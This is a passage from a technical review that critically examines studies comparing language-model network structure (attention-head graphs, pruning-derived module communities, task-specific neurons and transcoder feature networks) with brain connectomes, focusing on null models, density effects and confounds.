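| Qwen3-8B | 0.095 | 1.59 | 0.281 | 1.60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.098 | 1.38 | 0.299 | 1.59 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.114 | 1.22 | 0.340 | 1.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.138 | 1.19 | 0.341 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.169 | 0.92 | 0.580 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-6.9B after 8 billion tokens | 0.509 | 0.68 | 0.826 | 0.46 |
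| Pythia-6.9B after 63 billion tokens | 0.434 | 0.80 | 0.701 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-6.9B after 149 billion tokens | 0.172 | 0.83 | 0.403 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B after 300 billion tokens | 0.137 | 1.01 | 0.375 | 1.19 |

A lower loss always goes with a higher index, on both levels, among the six models and among all seven Pythia checkpoints. Six models would fall into this order by chance only once in 720 times, so the association needs an explanation.

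The simplest alternative explanation is model size. Ranking the six models by performance gives the same order as ranking them by number of parameters, so anything that increases with size, such as knowledge of geography, would correlate with performance equally well. Training time confounds the comparison between checkpoints in the same way. The closest to an equal-size comparison is between Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B, where Qwen's index is 0.21 higher on Level 1 but less than 0.01 higher on Level 2.

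The number of heads can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both have 1,152 heads in 36 layers, yet their indices on Level 1 are 1.22 and 1.59. The number of heads in Pythia also stays the same during training. The index must therefore reflect something about the weights, though not necessarily anything specific to reasoning.

The order is less consistent when the two sets of results are combined. After 149 billion tokens, Pythia has a much lower loss than Llama-3.2-1B on Level 2 but also a lower index. At the end of training, its loss on Level 1 matches that of Llama-3.2-3B, but its index is 1.01 against 1.19. These comparisons, like those between Qwen and Llama, are rough because the model families split text into different tokens, which affects the loss per token.

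The variation between runs is also puzzling. On Level 1, the six models' standard deviations over three runs range from 0.19 to 0.49. For every pair of neighboring models in the ranking, at least one standard deviation is larger than the gap between the models' averages. With so much noise, such a perfect order of averages would be surprising, unless the standard deviations are in different units from the index.

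A network usually counts as a small world only if its small-world index is above 1. Llama-3.2-1B and six of the seven Pythia checkpoints fall below 1 on both levels, yet Huang and colleagues describe small-world organization as a general feature of language models. Their results better support the narrower claim that the index rises with size and training and passes 1 in the larger or more thoroughly trained models.

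### Clustering built into correlation graphs

Even an index above 1 is hard to interpret, because correlations tend to form triangles whatever the signals are. The reason is geometric. One can picture each signal as an arrow, with the correlation between two signals equal to the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to 36.9 degrees. If A and B are 36.9 degrees apart, and so are B and C, then A and C can be at most 73.7 degrees apart, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.28. In general,

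r_AC ≥ r_AB r_BC − √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²))

The correlation is often higher than this minimum. If A and C are related only through B, their correlation is 0.64, so a cutoff of 0.6 would link all three in a triangle even though A and C have no direct relationship. *Introduction to correlation networks* (Masuda, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) notes that thresholding produces high clustering even when the data are random and independent.

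In *Small-world topology of functional connectivity in randomly connected dynamical systems*, Hlinka, Hartman and Paluš (2012) used a simulation to show that correlations can make a randomly wired network appear small-world. They wired 100 units together at random, let each unit's activity depend on its neighbors' previous activity plus noise, and correlated the units' activity over 300 time steps. They then built a graph from the strongest correlations, keeping as many as there were wires. The clustering of this graph was 0.236, compared with 0.108 for the wiring, while the average path was only slightly longer. Its small-world index was 2.04, although the wiring had no small-world structure, and a longer recording would not remove this bias. The index is higher than any that Huang and colleagues report, though Hlinka and colleagues used path length instead of efficiency and kept only about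 10% of the pairs.

The exact bound doesn't apply to the similarity between two heads' queries. Head B could share one direction with A and a different one with C, leaving A and C unrelated. But if B's queries overlap with those of both A and C in most directions, A and C must also overlap. Depth probably adds more triangles. Masuda and colleagues point out that being laid out in space is enough to make networks tend to be clustered, and a model's layers form a line along which neighbors resemble one another.

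Huang and colleagues compared their networks with degree-preserving random graphs, which lack this built-in clustering. For the procedure, they cite Hosseini and Kesler (2013), *Influence of Choice of Null Network on Small-World Parameters*, but Hosseini and Kesler call such graphs "not a good choice for benchmarking small-world parameters" of correlation networks. They tested two alternatives on networks of gray-matter volume. One generates random covariance matrices matched to the real one, and the other shuffles the original measurements and recalculates the correlations. Both gave lower relative clustering than the degree-preserving graphs.

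The choice of null model also affected comparisons between groups. Healthy children had significantly higher relative clustering than survivors of leukemia when Hosseini and Kesler used degree-preserving graphs (p = 0.046), but not when they used matched covariance matrices (p = 0.15) or shuffled data (p = 0.37). They consider none of the three methods ideal, since matched covariance matrices don't preserve each node's number of links and shuffling weakens the correlations. The ranking of language models could be just as sensitive to the choice of null model.

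Other researchers change how they calculate the links instead of changing the null model. *Clustering coefficients for correlation networks* (2018) recommends partial correlation, which removes indirect relationships, and *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information* found that measures calculated from many nodes at once largely correct the inflated clustering. Huang and colleagues used neither kind of correction. Shuffling the order of the puzzles separately for each head would be an easy first check and would show how much similarity arises by chance.

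In a graph this dense, the efficiency part of the index adds little evidence of short paths. With 25% of pairs linked, efficiency is highest when every unlinked pair is two steps apart, which gives 0.25 + 0.75 × ½ = 0.625. A large random graph whose nodes have similar numbers of links already reaches this maximum, so the index can exceed 1 only through clustering, which correlation inflates.

The small-world index can be high even for a disconnected network. Suppose the heads form four equal groups, with every possible link inside each group and none between groups. Clustering is 1, compared with 0.25 for a random graph, and efficiency is 0.25, compared with 0.625. The index is the product of these two ratios, 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, which is about the same as for Qwen3-8B.

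Values below 1 may have a different cause. Hosseini and Kesler found that degree-preserving random graphs are more clustered when a network's links are concentrated on certain nodes. In an extreme case, half of the heads all link to one another and the other half have no links. In this graph, 25% of the pairs are linked, and the links can't be rearranged without changing how many each head has, so the index is exactly 1. A head-similarity score that favors heads with many directions could push a network toward this shape.

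Huang and colleagues tried a range of densities and chose to keep 25% of pairs because it was a consistent setting for comparing model families. If "consistent" means that the expected order appeared most clearly at 25%, the choice biases the comparison toward that order. They don't report the index at other densities.

### Important heads and the links between communities

To explain the association, Huang and colleagues looked at individual heads in one model, Llama-3.2-3B. They measured a head's importance by how quickly the loss on the correct answers changes when the head's output is scaled slightly up or down. They then used the Louvain algorithm to find communities and gave each head two scores. The core score is the share of the head's total link weight that stays inside its community. The bridge score is the weighted participation coefficient, which is high when a head's links are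 spread over many communities.

Among the most important quarter of the heads, 89.3% had a bridge score at or below the median, compared with 36.9% of the rest. Important heads were also more likely to have a core score above the median (49.4% compared with 23.8%). The two results overlap, because a head with 90% of its link weight inside its community must have a bridge score between 0.18 and 0.19, depending on how widely it spreads the rest. The core score figures are odd because they imply that only about 30% of all heads are above the median, when close to half should be unless many heads are tied.

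Neuroscientists often expect the opposite, that the most important nodes are those connecting different communities. One possible reason for the difference is that the model solves these puzzles mainly with specialized heads, while heads with links to many communities respond to general features of the text, such as its length. But the result may also come from the way heads without links are scored. Under Huang and colleagues' formula, a head with no links has a core score of 0 and a bridge score of 1, as if it were the best possible connector. If unimportant heads often have no links, important heads will have lower bridge scores on average, even if the scores are unrelated to importance among heads that do have links. Huang and colleagues don't say how many heads have no links. Repeating the comparison without those heads would show whether they explain the result.

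Layer position could have a similar effect. If communities are mostly blocks of neighboring layers, a head in the middle of a block will have most of its links within that block, while a head near a boundary will have links split between two blocks. Important heads would then have low bridge scores if they tended to be in the middle of blocks. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) found that important heads are rare and unevenly distributed across layers in Llama-3.1-8B, where fewer than 7% of heads had an importance score above 0.001 on eight reasoning functions. Comparing important and unimportant heads within the same layer would separate the effect of position from that of connectivity.

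Even if the result passed these checks, it would be weak evidence about the value of connectors. A link means that two heads' queries vary together from puzzle to puzzle. A head with links to several communities therefore resembles several kinds of head, but doesn't necessarily pass information between them.

### Pruning by core and bridge scores

Huang and colleagues tested their idea by pruning, which makes a model smaller by setting some of its weights to zero. Their method, Small-World Allocation (SWA), decides how much to remove from each part of the model, and an existing method, SparseGPT or Wanda, then chooses the individual weights. Each head's pruning priority is

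p = B(1 − C)

where B and C are now the percentile ranks of its bridge and core scores. A head with a low bridge score or a high core score loses fewer weights. The average priority in a layer determines how much to remove from the whole layer, including its MLP block.

SWA gave the lowest perplexity on Wikipedia text for all six models, whether Huang and colleagues removed 50% or 70% of the weights. Its largest gain over the best competing allocation method was 20%, for Qwen3-8B with SparseGPT at 70%, where perplexity was 20.1 instead of 25.1. SWA also gave the highest average accuracy on seven question-answering and commonsense benchmarks. With Wanda at 70%, for example, Llama-3-8B scored 37.9% with SWA, 35.9% with the best competitor and 27.6% with uniform pruning.

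The advantage depends somewhat on the puzzles used to build the graph. When Huang and colleagues built it from three other benchmarks, SWA's perplexity for Llama-3-8B at 70% was between 40.8 and 42.6, above the 40.4 of a competing method.

They also tested the head scores and layer scores separately on Qwen3-8B. The table shows perplexity with 70% of the weights removed.

| How SWA distributes the pruning | SparseGPT | Wanda |
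|---|---|---|
| Uniformly (no SWA) | 30.1 | 71.1 |
| By head scores only | 40.1 | 97.6 |
| By layer scores only | 30.3 | 58.3 |
| By both | 20.1 | 52.6 |

Sparing the heads with high core and low bridge scores tests the idea most directly, but doing only this harmed the model more than uniform pruning did. The head scores helped only when combined with the layer scores. With Wanda, most of the gain came from the layer scores, which also control the pruning of MLP weights that aren't in the graph. The results therefore show that the scores contain some useful information about where a model can tolerate pruning, but not that the model needs heads with these particular connections. Shuffling the scores among the heads of each layer would test whether the head-level pattern matters.

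The evidence about reasoning is weaker than the evidence about perplexity. Huang and colleagues tested the pruned Qwen3-8B on abstract grid puzzles, but checked only whether it produced a grid of the right shape, not whether the answer was correct. SWA made the fewest errors on all six puzzle types, but on each type its lead over the next-best method was smaller than the variation between runs.

SWA also preserved the small-world index better than the other methods. This doesn't show that a higher index protects performance, because any method that does less damage will leave the heads' activity, and therefore the graph, closer to the original. When SparseGPT removed half of Qwen3-14B's weights, using SWA instead of uniform pruning raised the index from 0.80 to 1.14, but average accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.1%. After uniform pruning, Llama-3.2-3B had a higher index than Qwen3-14B (0.84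 against 0.80) but much lower accuracy (45.5% against 57.1%).

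## Whether communities line up with cognitive functions

Some communities in the brain match areas with known functions, but Huang and colleagues did not examine what their communities of attention heads do. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) examined this for blocks of weights in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, and found communities with distinct mixtures of skills that did not match standard categories of human cognition. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) started from tasks instead of a network in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found largely separate sets of neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

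### Linking skills to weights through pruning

Bhandari and colleagues studied three related models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2, Llama 2-Chat and Vicuna. They sorted 53 skills from the cognitive science literature into four categories: 16 for attention, processing speed and memory; 17 for executive functions such as planning; 12 for language; and 8 for social skills. They then collected 174 multiple-choice datasets and had GPT-3.5 choose the skills needed for each of up to 100 questions per dataset. The strength of the link between a skill and a dataset is the number of questions for which GPT-3.5 chose that skill.

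To link datasets to weights, they used a pruning method called LLM-Pruner. It estimates how much the model's loss on a dataset would change without a given weight, mainly by multiplying the weight by the gradient of the loss, and it removes the groups of weights that matter least. Bhandari and colleagues pruned the model separately for each dataset, which gave them 174 pruned versions. Their nodes, which they call modules, are the seven weight matrices in each layer (four for attention and three for the MLP block). They don't state a total, but Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so there would be 224 modules if they used every layer. The link between dataset j and module k is

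Dⱼₖ = (1 − |Δaccⱼ|) × (share of module k's weights that survive pruning)

where Δaccⱼ is the change in accuracy on the dataset after pruning.

This gives a three-part network of skills, datasets and modules. The next step removes the datasets by adding up every route from a skill s to a module k, and the one after that removes the skills:

Rₛₖ = Σⱼ Nₛⱼ Dⱼₖ

Pₖₗ = Σₛ Rₛₖ Rₛₗ

Here Nₛⱼ is the number of questions in dataset j that need skill s, and Pₖₗ is the link between modules k and l. Suppose 60 questions in one dataset and 10 in another need a skill. Module k keeps 80% of its weights after pruning for the first dataset and 70% after pruning for the second, while module l keeps 70% and 80%. If accuracy doesn't change, R is 60 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.7 = 55 for module k and 50 for module l, so this skill adds 55 × 50 = 2,750 to their link.

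A strong link between two modules in Bhandari and colleagues' network means that both kept many of their weights when the researchers pruned the model for datasets that need the same skills. The paper describes these links as "co-activation", but the calculation doesn't measure whether two modules are active at the same time. The network therefore shows neither functional nor structural connectivity in the usual sense.

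The projection also tends to hide differences between modules. If each module kept about the same share of its weights whatever the dataset, every link would be roughly proportional to bₖbₗ, where bₖ is the share that module k keeps. This is the link strength expected by chance from the modules' degrees, so every division into communities would have a modularity Q close to 0. Any real communities must come from differences between the datasets' pruning patterns.

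Bhandari and colleagues found such differences, both between groups of datasets and between their pruned models and randomly pruned ones. But they thinned the module network randomly, which produces a different network each time. They ran the Louvain algorithm 100 times and combined the results, which makes the communities more stable for one thinned network, but another thinned network might have different ones.

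### Distinct skills but no match with cognitive categories

Bhandari and colleagues also built a network of skills by linking those that rely on the same modules. They compared its communities with the four categories using the adjusted Rand index, which counts the pairs of skills that are together in both groupings or apart in both, and corrects for chance. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08 across all three models, two pruning strategies and every amount of pruning.

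The mismatch between communities and cognitive functions may be due as much to the skill labels as to the models. Several skills on the list, such as echoic memory (briefly retaining a sound) and auditory processing speed, have no obvious role in answering a written question. The list also puts reasoning and working memory in different categories, although a hard problem usually needs both. If the pruning patterns are similar across datasets, the skill network mainly reflects how often GPT-3.5 chose each skill. Brain data labeled this way might show the same mismatch.

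The module communities had different skill profiles, with a p-value below 0.05 in every setting. However, the links between modules depend on their skill profiles, so the method itself creates some difference between communities. The test is also sensitive to very small differences if it treats the tags from up to 17,400 questions as independent. Shuffling the skill tags among the datasets and repeating the whole analysis would show how much the profiles differ by chance.

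Most modules had a participation coefficient between 0.6 and 1, which Bhandari and colleagues interpret as strong integration between communities. But every module would score 0.8 in a network with no community structure, where each module spreads its links evenly over five equal groups.

### Fine-tuning one community at a time

If a community specializes in certain skills, training only that community should improve those skills efficiently. Bhandari and colleagues chose datasets that matched each community's skill profile and fine-tuned the model on them, training only the community's modules, a random set of the same size, or all modules.

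Training all modules gave the highest accuracy. Training the matching community changed the weights most but did not clearly improve accuracy over training the random set. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is distributed across communities.

The random set was a demanding control because each module in it was the same kind of matrix as the one it replaced and came from only one or two layers away. Neighboring layers often do similar work, so the experiment tests whether the exact layer matters. A community could still be a better choice than a set from a distant part of the model. The validation sets had 100 samples, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, which could easily hide a small advantage. Training everything adjusts many more weights, so its success is also weak evidence for distributed knowledge.

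### The comparison with birds and small mammals

Bhandari and colleagues distinguish three types of nervous system. In their account, the octopus has strong localization, with parts that work almost independently. The human brain is a small world with some links between specialized communities. Birds and small mammals have weak localization, with extensive links between communities. They group language models with birds and small mammals because the models' skills are spread over many modules and fine-tuning a particular community has no special benefit.

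Research on brain wiring doesn't support such a sharp division between humans and birds. *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* (Shanahan, Bingman and colleagues, 2013) combined more than four decades of studies that traced nerve fibers in pigeons into a network of 52 regions. The network had communities, small-world structure and a connective core of hubs, as in mammals. Its clustering was 0.365 and its average path was 2.40 steps, compared with 0.251 and 2.31 in random networks with the same degrees, which gives a small-world index of about 1.4. Shanahan and colleagues concluded that bird and mammal brains follow the same organizational principles.

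*Connectomes*, a 2023 review, describes the pigeon network as the only bird connectome available and its largest communities as functionally analogous to those in humans. The pigeon's communities include a visual and an auditory one, and songbirds have a region that controls song, so this evidence doesn't suggest that functions are weakly localized in birds. *A blueprint of mammalian cortical connectomes* reports that both the mouse and the macaque have a densely linked core surrounded by less connected areas. It also finds differences between species, but they don't follow body size, since the marmoset, a monkey, resembles the mouse more than it resembles the macaque.

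Bhandari and colleagues did not compare their networks with data from any animal. To support the analogy, they would need a measure that reliably separates birds and small mammals from humans, calculated the same way for brains and models. Trained models would have to resemble birds and small mammals on that measure, and untrained copies would have to differ from them. Evidence from damage would also help. If localization is weaker in birds, injuring one community should affect a wider range of abilities in birds than in humans, and switching off a community in a language model should have similarly broad effects.

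### Separate neurons for four kinds of task

Han and colleagues studied six models with between 24 and 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. They assembled 46 tasks in four domains, and they associate each domain with a different network in the human brain. Every task consists of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers. For example, "132 − 129 =" is paired with "130 − 129 =", and a sentence beginning "The actresses" with one beginning "The actress". They kept only pairs where the model answered both questions correctly.

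To find the MLP neurons that matter for a task, they used attribution patching, which estimates what would happen if a neuron took its value from the other version of the question. A neuron's score is

a = (z_original − z_alternative) × g

where z is the neuron's activity on each version and g is the gradient, meaning how strongly the model's preference for the right answer depends on that activity. A neuron with an activity of 2.0 on one version and 0.5 on the other, and a gradient of 0.4, scores 0.6. They added up the scores over all the pairs in a task and selected the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 per model.

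Two tasks in the same domain shared an average of 12.9% of their combined top neurons, compared with 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. When Han and colleagues grouped the tasks into four clusters using only this overlap, the clusters matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78.

They then ablated the neurons selected for one task and tested the model on another. They replaced the neurons' activity with the values from the alternative version of the question rather than setting it to zero. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't.

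| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost, same domain | Accuracy lost, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

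This is much stronger evidence of specialization than a community with a distinct skill profile, because ablating the neurons selected for one task also affected other tasks of the same kind. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in ablation effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

The neuron sets for different domains are also only partly distinct. Two random sets, each containing 0.1% of the neurons, would overlap by only about 0.05%, so even tasks in different domains overlap about 60 times as much as expected by chance. The contrast between within-domain and between-domain overlap shrinks with larger sets. At the top 5% of neurons, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. Ablating the top 5% in Qwen2.5-32B lowered scores by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points outside it.

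The size of the ablation effects also depends on the replacement values. Values from the alternative question push the model toward a wrong answer. When Han and colleagues used average values instead in Qwen2.5-32B, the loss within a domain fell from 32.9 to 8.0 points for formal reasoning and from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning. The model can therefore perform fairly well without these neurons, although the losses were still greater within domains than between them.

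### Wording, answers and the brain labels

Tasks within a domain also use similar words, which could make their neurons overlap. Han and colleagues checked this by clustering the tasks by how similar their prompts were, using four language measures. The clusters based on sentence meaning matched the domains best, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, half the figure for neurons. Domain still predicted overlap after they corrected for sentence meaning, but its standardized effect was 0.14, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 after correcting for the other measures.

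These checks cover the questions but not the answers. The researchers measured each neuron's score just before the answer, and most of the selected neurons were in the middle and later layers, so some may just make certain output words more likely. For instance, all nine arithmetic tasks have numerical answers, while the physical tasks have answers such as "floats" or "sinks". Arithmetic questions with yes-or-no answers would help separate the type of reasoning from the type of answer.

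As another control, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Small, which can do most of the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. The standardized difference between same-domain and cross-domain overlap was about half as large as in the weakest of the six large models, and came mostly from language. They conclude that the separation depends on whether the model can solve the tasks. But on most reasoning pairs, GPT-2 ranked the same answer higher for both versions, so there was little task-specific computation to detect. Testing a series of models with gradually improving accuracy would be more informative.

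The claim that the domains match human brain networks is partly an assumption. Han and colleagues note that nobody has tested many of their tasks in a brain scanner, so they assigned those tasks to networks by what each network generally does.

### Borrowing the neuroscientist's localizer

Neuroscientists often find a functional network with a localizer, an experiment that compares activity in two conditions. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this method to 18 models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, then selected the hidden-state coordinates at each layer's output that were most reliably more active for the sentences than for the made-up strings.

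In the ten models they tested by ablation, removing the top 1% of these coordinates severely damaged language ability, while removing random coordinates had little effect. They also looked for units specialized for reasoning, by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and for social inference, by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. They found specialized units for reasoning in three of the ten models and for social inference in four.

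Those models had no more than 13 billion parameters, so specialization might have appeared only in larger ones. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested this with 16 models of up to 90 billion parameters, including five that also process images. Removing the units selected by the social and mathematical localizers did not reduce performance significantly more than removing random ones. On a mathematics benchmark, removing the least active units reduced performance the most. Removing units selected by the mathematical localizer affected social tasks more than removing those selected by the social localizer.

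The results for language also differ from those of Han and colleagues, whose language neurons hardly affected other domains. AlKhamissi and colleagues report that a model without its language units can't understand its input, and so fails at any task posed in words. The difference probably comes from the comparisons used to select the units. AlKhamissi and colleagues contrasted sentences with made-up words, which selects units involved in almost any reading. Among hidden-state coordinates, these could include outliers that a random control would miss. Han and colleagues compared sentences that differ in one word. Both sentences require reading, so their difference isolates a detail such as singular or plural.

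Attribution patching similarly excludes shared processing when applied to reasoning tasks. A neuron with the same activity on both versions of a question scores zero, even if the model couldn't answer either version without it. The 3.0% overlap between domains therefore applies only to the neurons that distinguish one answer from another, and the domains may share much more of the earlier processing.

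### Groups of sparse features

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, grouped sparse features by how they respond to different tasks. In Gemma 2 2B they settled on 270 groups, called parcels, and labeled each with a description such as "contradiction analysis". Suppressing the parcels most closely linked to a capability lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated parcels did. The researchers had also used the effects of interventions to choose these links, so the result confirms the links only if the test examples were new. Parcels in different models partly matched. The researchers say that their comparisons with people do not imply biological equivalence.

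### Why the answers differ

| Study | Units | How the researchers selected or grouped them | Match with cognitive functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and colleagues | Weight modules | Communities in a network built from pruning and skill tags | None beyond chance |
| Han and colleagues | MLP neurons | Estimated effect on the answer in each task | Strong, but weaker for social reasoning |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Hidden-state coordinates | Difference in activity between two conditions | Language in all models, others in some |
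| Jamaa and colleagues | Hidden-state coordinates | Difference in activity between two conditions | None for mathematics or social inference |
| Sun and colleagues (NeuroCogMap) | Sparse features | Similar responses across tasks | Selective links between parcels and capabilities |

The difference in unit size can explain much of the disagreement between Bhandari and colleagues and Han and colleagues. In Han and colleagues' models, the four domains rely on different neurons within the same middle and later layers. A weight module covers a whole layer of neurons (11,008 in the MLP block of Llama 2 7B). If pruning for arithmetic and pruning for social reasoning each keep 75% of a matrix, the module gets the same score for both, even if the surviving weights belong to different neurons. A network of modules could therefore miss even extensive specialization among neurons.

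Model size could also matter, because Bhandari and colleagues studied much smaller and older models. Applying attribution patching to Llama 2 7B and summing the scores within each weight matrix would separate the two explanations. If the domains were distinct among neurons but not among matrices, the choice of unit would be responsible. Size can't fully explain the mixed localizer results, because Jamaa and colleagues included models as large as most of those Han and colleagues studied.

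The two studies' choices of tasks also favor different answers. Han and colleagues designed or selected each task to represent one domain, and compared questions that differ in a single respect. Most of Bhandari and colleagues' datasets are broad exams and benchmarks, where one question may need several skills. Their community detection can group modules without using the cognitive categories as input, but it can't recover distinctions that the datasets and tags blur.

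Selecting units by their effects instead of their activity helps explain why Han and colleagues succeeded where the localizers often failed. A unit can be more active during a social story without helping the model answer questions about it. Bhandari and colleagues also estimated effects from gradients, using LLM-Pruner, but they lost that information when they reduced millions of estimates to one fraction per matrix.

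## Feature and attention networks compared numerically with the cortex

Some researchers compare models with brains using network statistics, regardless of what the parts of those networks do. Deng and Jin (2026) make the strongest claim of this kind in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*. They report that two small Google models, Gemma 3 270M and Gemma 3 1B, show four signatures of cortical networks "at quantitatively similar values": small-world topology, communities, scale-free hubs (a few nodes with far more links than the rest) and a dissociation between structure and function. They suggest, based on these results, that learning to predict text pushes a model toward a cortex-like organization.

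### Four signatures in Gemma 3

Their nodes are sparse features from transcoders. A transcoder is a separate network that imitates one MLP block but uses only a few of its own units at a time. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the standard design, which reads the block's input h, computes a long list z that is mostly zeros, and reconstructs the block's output from it:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

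h′ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here f sets weak values to zero, and each entry of z is a feature. Deng and Jin used skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from h to h′. Their transcoders came from Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools that Google DeepMind (2025) released for the Gemma 3 models. They have 16,384 features per layer.

Deng and Jin ran a million tokens of educational web pages through each model and built one network per layer from the features that were active together. They found that the hubs and communities had interpretable meanings, ranging from pieces of words to syntax and subject matter. In their published abstract, they give no values for the four signatures in either the models or the cortex. They also don't define a link, state the threshold, name their null models, or mention an untrained model or shuffled activations. Readers therefore can't check the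 claim of similar values from the abstract.

The one exponent it does give is d_B ≈ 1.35. By convention, d_B describes how the number of boxes needed to cover a network falls as the boxes get larger:

N(ℓ) ∝ ℓ^(−d_B)

Each box holds nodes that are fewer than ℓ steps apart. With an exponent of 1.35, doubling ℓ cuts the number of boxes by a factor of about 2.5. Deng and Jin found this scaling only at distances shorter than the diameter of a community. Distances come in whole steps, and a small-world network is usually only a few steps across, so the exponent may be based on only a handful of data points.

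Deng and Jin also computed a spectral heat capacity, which tracks how quickly a signal spreading along the links loses its detail. Peaks mark the scales at which a network has structure. They found a single peak that sharpens in deeper layers. A single peak isn't distinctive, because a network in which every node links to every other also produces one.

The dissociation between structure and function is the easiest signature to reproduce, since any two unrelated networks have it. In the brain, structure and function usually match in part, so a meaningful resemblance would need a similar partial match. The comparison also depends on what counts as structure, because features in the same layer have no direct connections. One candidate is the geometry of feature directions. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that groups of features that occurred together also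 lay close together in space, far more than they would if the geometry were random. They compared one such group, for math and code, to a functional lobe of the brain.

### Hubs from frequency alone

Much depends on how a study turns co-activation into links. Suppose two common features each fire on 10% of a million tokens and are unrelated. They will fire together about 10,000 times. Two rare features that fire on the same 100 tokens, and nowhere else, fire together only 100 times. Judged by raw counts, the unrelated pair has the stronger link by a factor of 100. Pointwise mutual information corrects for frequency:

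PMI = log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

It is 0 for the unrelated pair and 13.3 for the rare one.

Some sparse features fire far more often than others. According to *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), their firing rates tend toward a Zipf distribution, as word frequencies do. In the simplest version, the second most common item occurs half as often as the first, the third occurs a third as often, and so on.

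With raw counts, differences in how often features fire would be enough to create hubs. For example, a network could link every pair of 16,384 unrelated features expected to fire together at least 15 times in a million tokens. If the r-th most common feature fires on 1/(2r) of the tokens, two features are linked when the product of their ranks is at most 16,667. The most common feature is linked to every other, while about half of the features have only that one link. The number of links per feature follows a power law. No two features are more than two steps apart, and average clustering is about 0.5, roughly 800 times that of a random network with the same number of links. This network of unrelated features therefore has scale-free hubs and looks like an extreme small world.

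A degree-preserving null model would reveal that the small-world result is false. No other network has exactly these degrees, so the randomized copies would be identical to the original and the small-world index would be 1. But this null model can't test the hubs, because it keeps them. Shuffling each feature's activations across tokens, independently of the other features, would test both the small-world result and the hubs. It preserves how often each feature fires and destroys any relationship between features.

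Frequency doesn't explain communities as easily, but the structure of the text might. A page about chemistry activates chemistry features together, while a page about medieval history activates a different set. In 2001, Ramon Ferrer i Cancho and Ricard Solé found that a network linking English words that occur close together was a small world with a scale-free distribution of links. Building the same kind of network from the tokens that Deng and Jin used would show how much of the organization was already in the text.

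Such communities also occur outside language models. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applied PMI and the Leiden algorithm to sparse features from Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, and found 6 to 12 communities in each of its 18 layers.

### Testing for a power law

A network is scale-free if the share of nodes with k links falls as a power of k:

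p(k) ∝ k^(−α)

A power-law degree distribution often has an exponent α between 2 and 3. It forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, but a log-normal distribution can look almost as straight over a limited range. A proper test estimates α for nodes above some minimum degree, checks whether the data could plausibly have come from that power law, and compares its fit with that of alternatives such as the log-normal and the exponential.

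*Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) applied tests of this kind to nearly 1,000 social, biological, technological and information networks. Only 4% showed the strongest evidence of scale-free structure, and 52% showed the weakest. Deng and Jin's abstract mentions no comparison with alternatives.

It's also doubtful that the cortex is scale-free. In a functional network of brain regions, Sophie Achard and colleagues found in 2006 that the number of connections per region best fitted a power law with an exponential cutoff, so the largest hubs are smaller than a pure power law predicts. A language model with a scale-free network would differ from the brain in this respect.

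### Size, density and cortical values

van Wijk, Stam and Daffertshofer (2010), in *Comparing Brain Networks of Different Size and Connectivity Density Using Graph Theory*, warn that graph measures depend on the number of nodes and the average number of links, so comparing their values directly across networks can give spurious results. The difference in size between a brain network and a feature network is very large. Suppose a network of 100 brain regions and a network of 16,384 features both have an average of 10 links per node and a clustering coefficient of 0.3. A random network of the first size has a clustering of about 0.1, and one of the second size about 0.0006. Relative clustering is therefore about 3 in the brain and about 490 in the model, although the raw numbers are identical.

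Modularity (Q) changes with network density. The best division of a large random network has a Q of about 0.3 if nodes have 10 links on average, and about 0.1 if they have 100. A Q of 0.3 would not be unusual for a brain network, so a researcher can get a cortical value from a random network by choosing the threshold that sets its density.

Comparing the two Gemma models with each other is fairer, because their networks have the same number of features. But both models were given the same text, and the same team trained them and their transcoders, so their agreement can't establish a connection to the cortex.

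### Attention heads and seven brain networks

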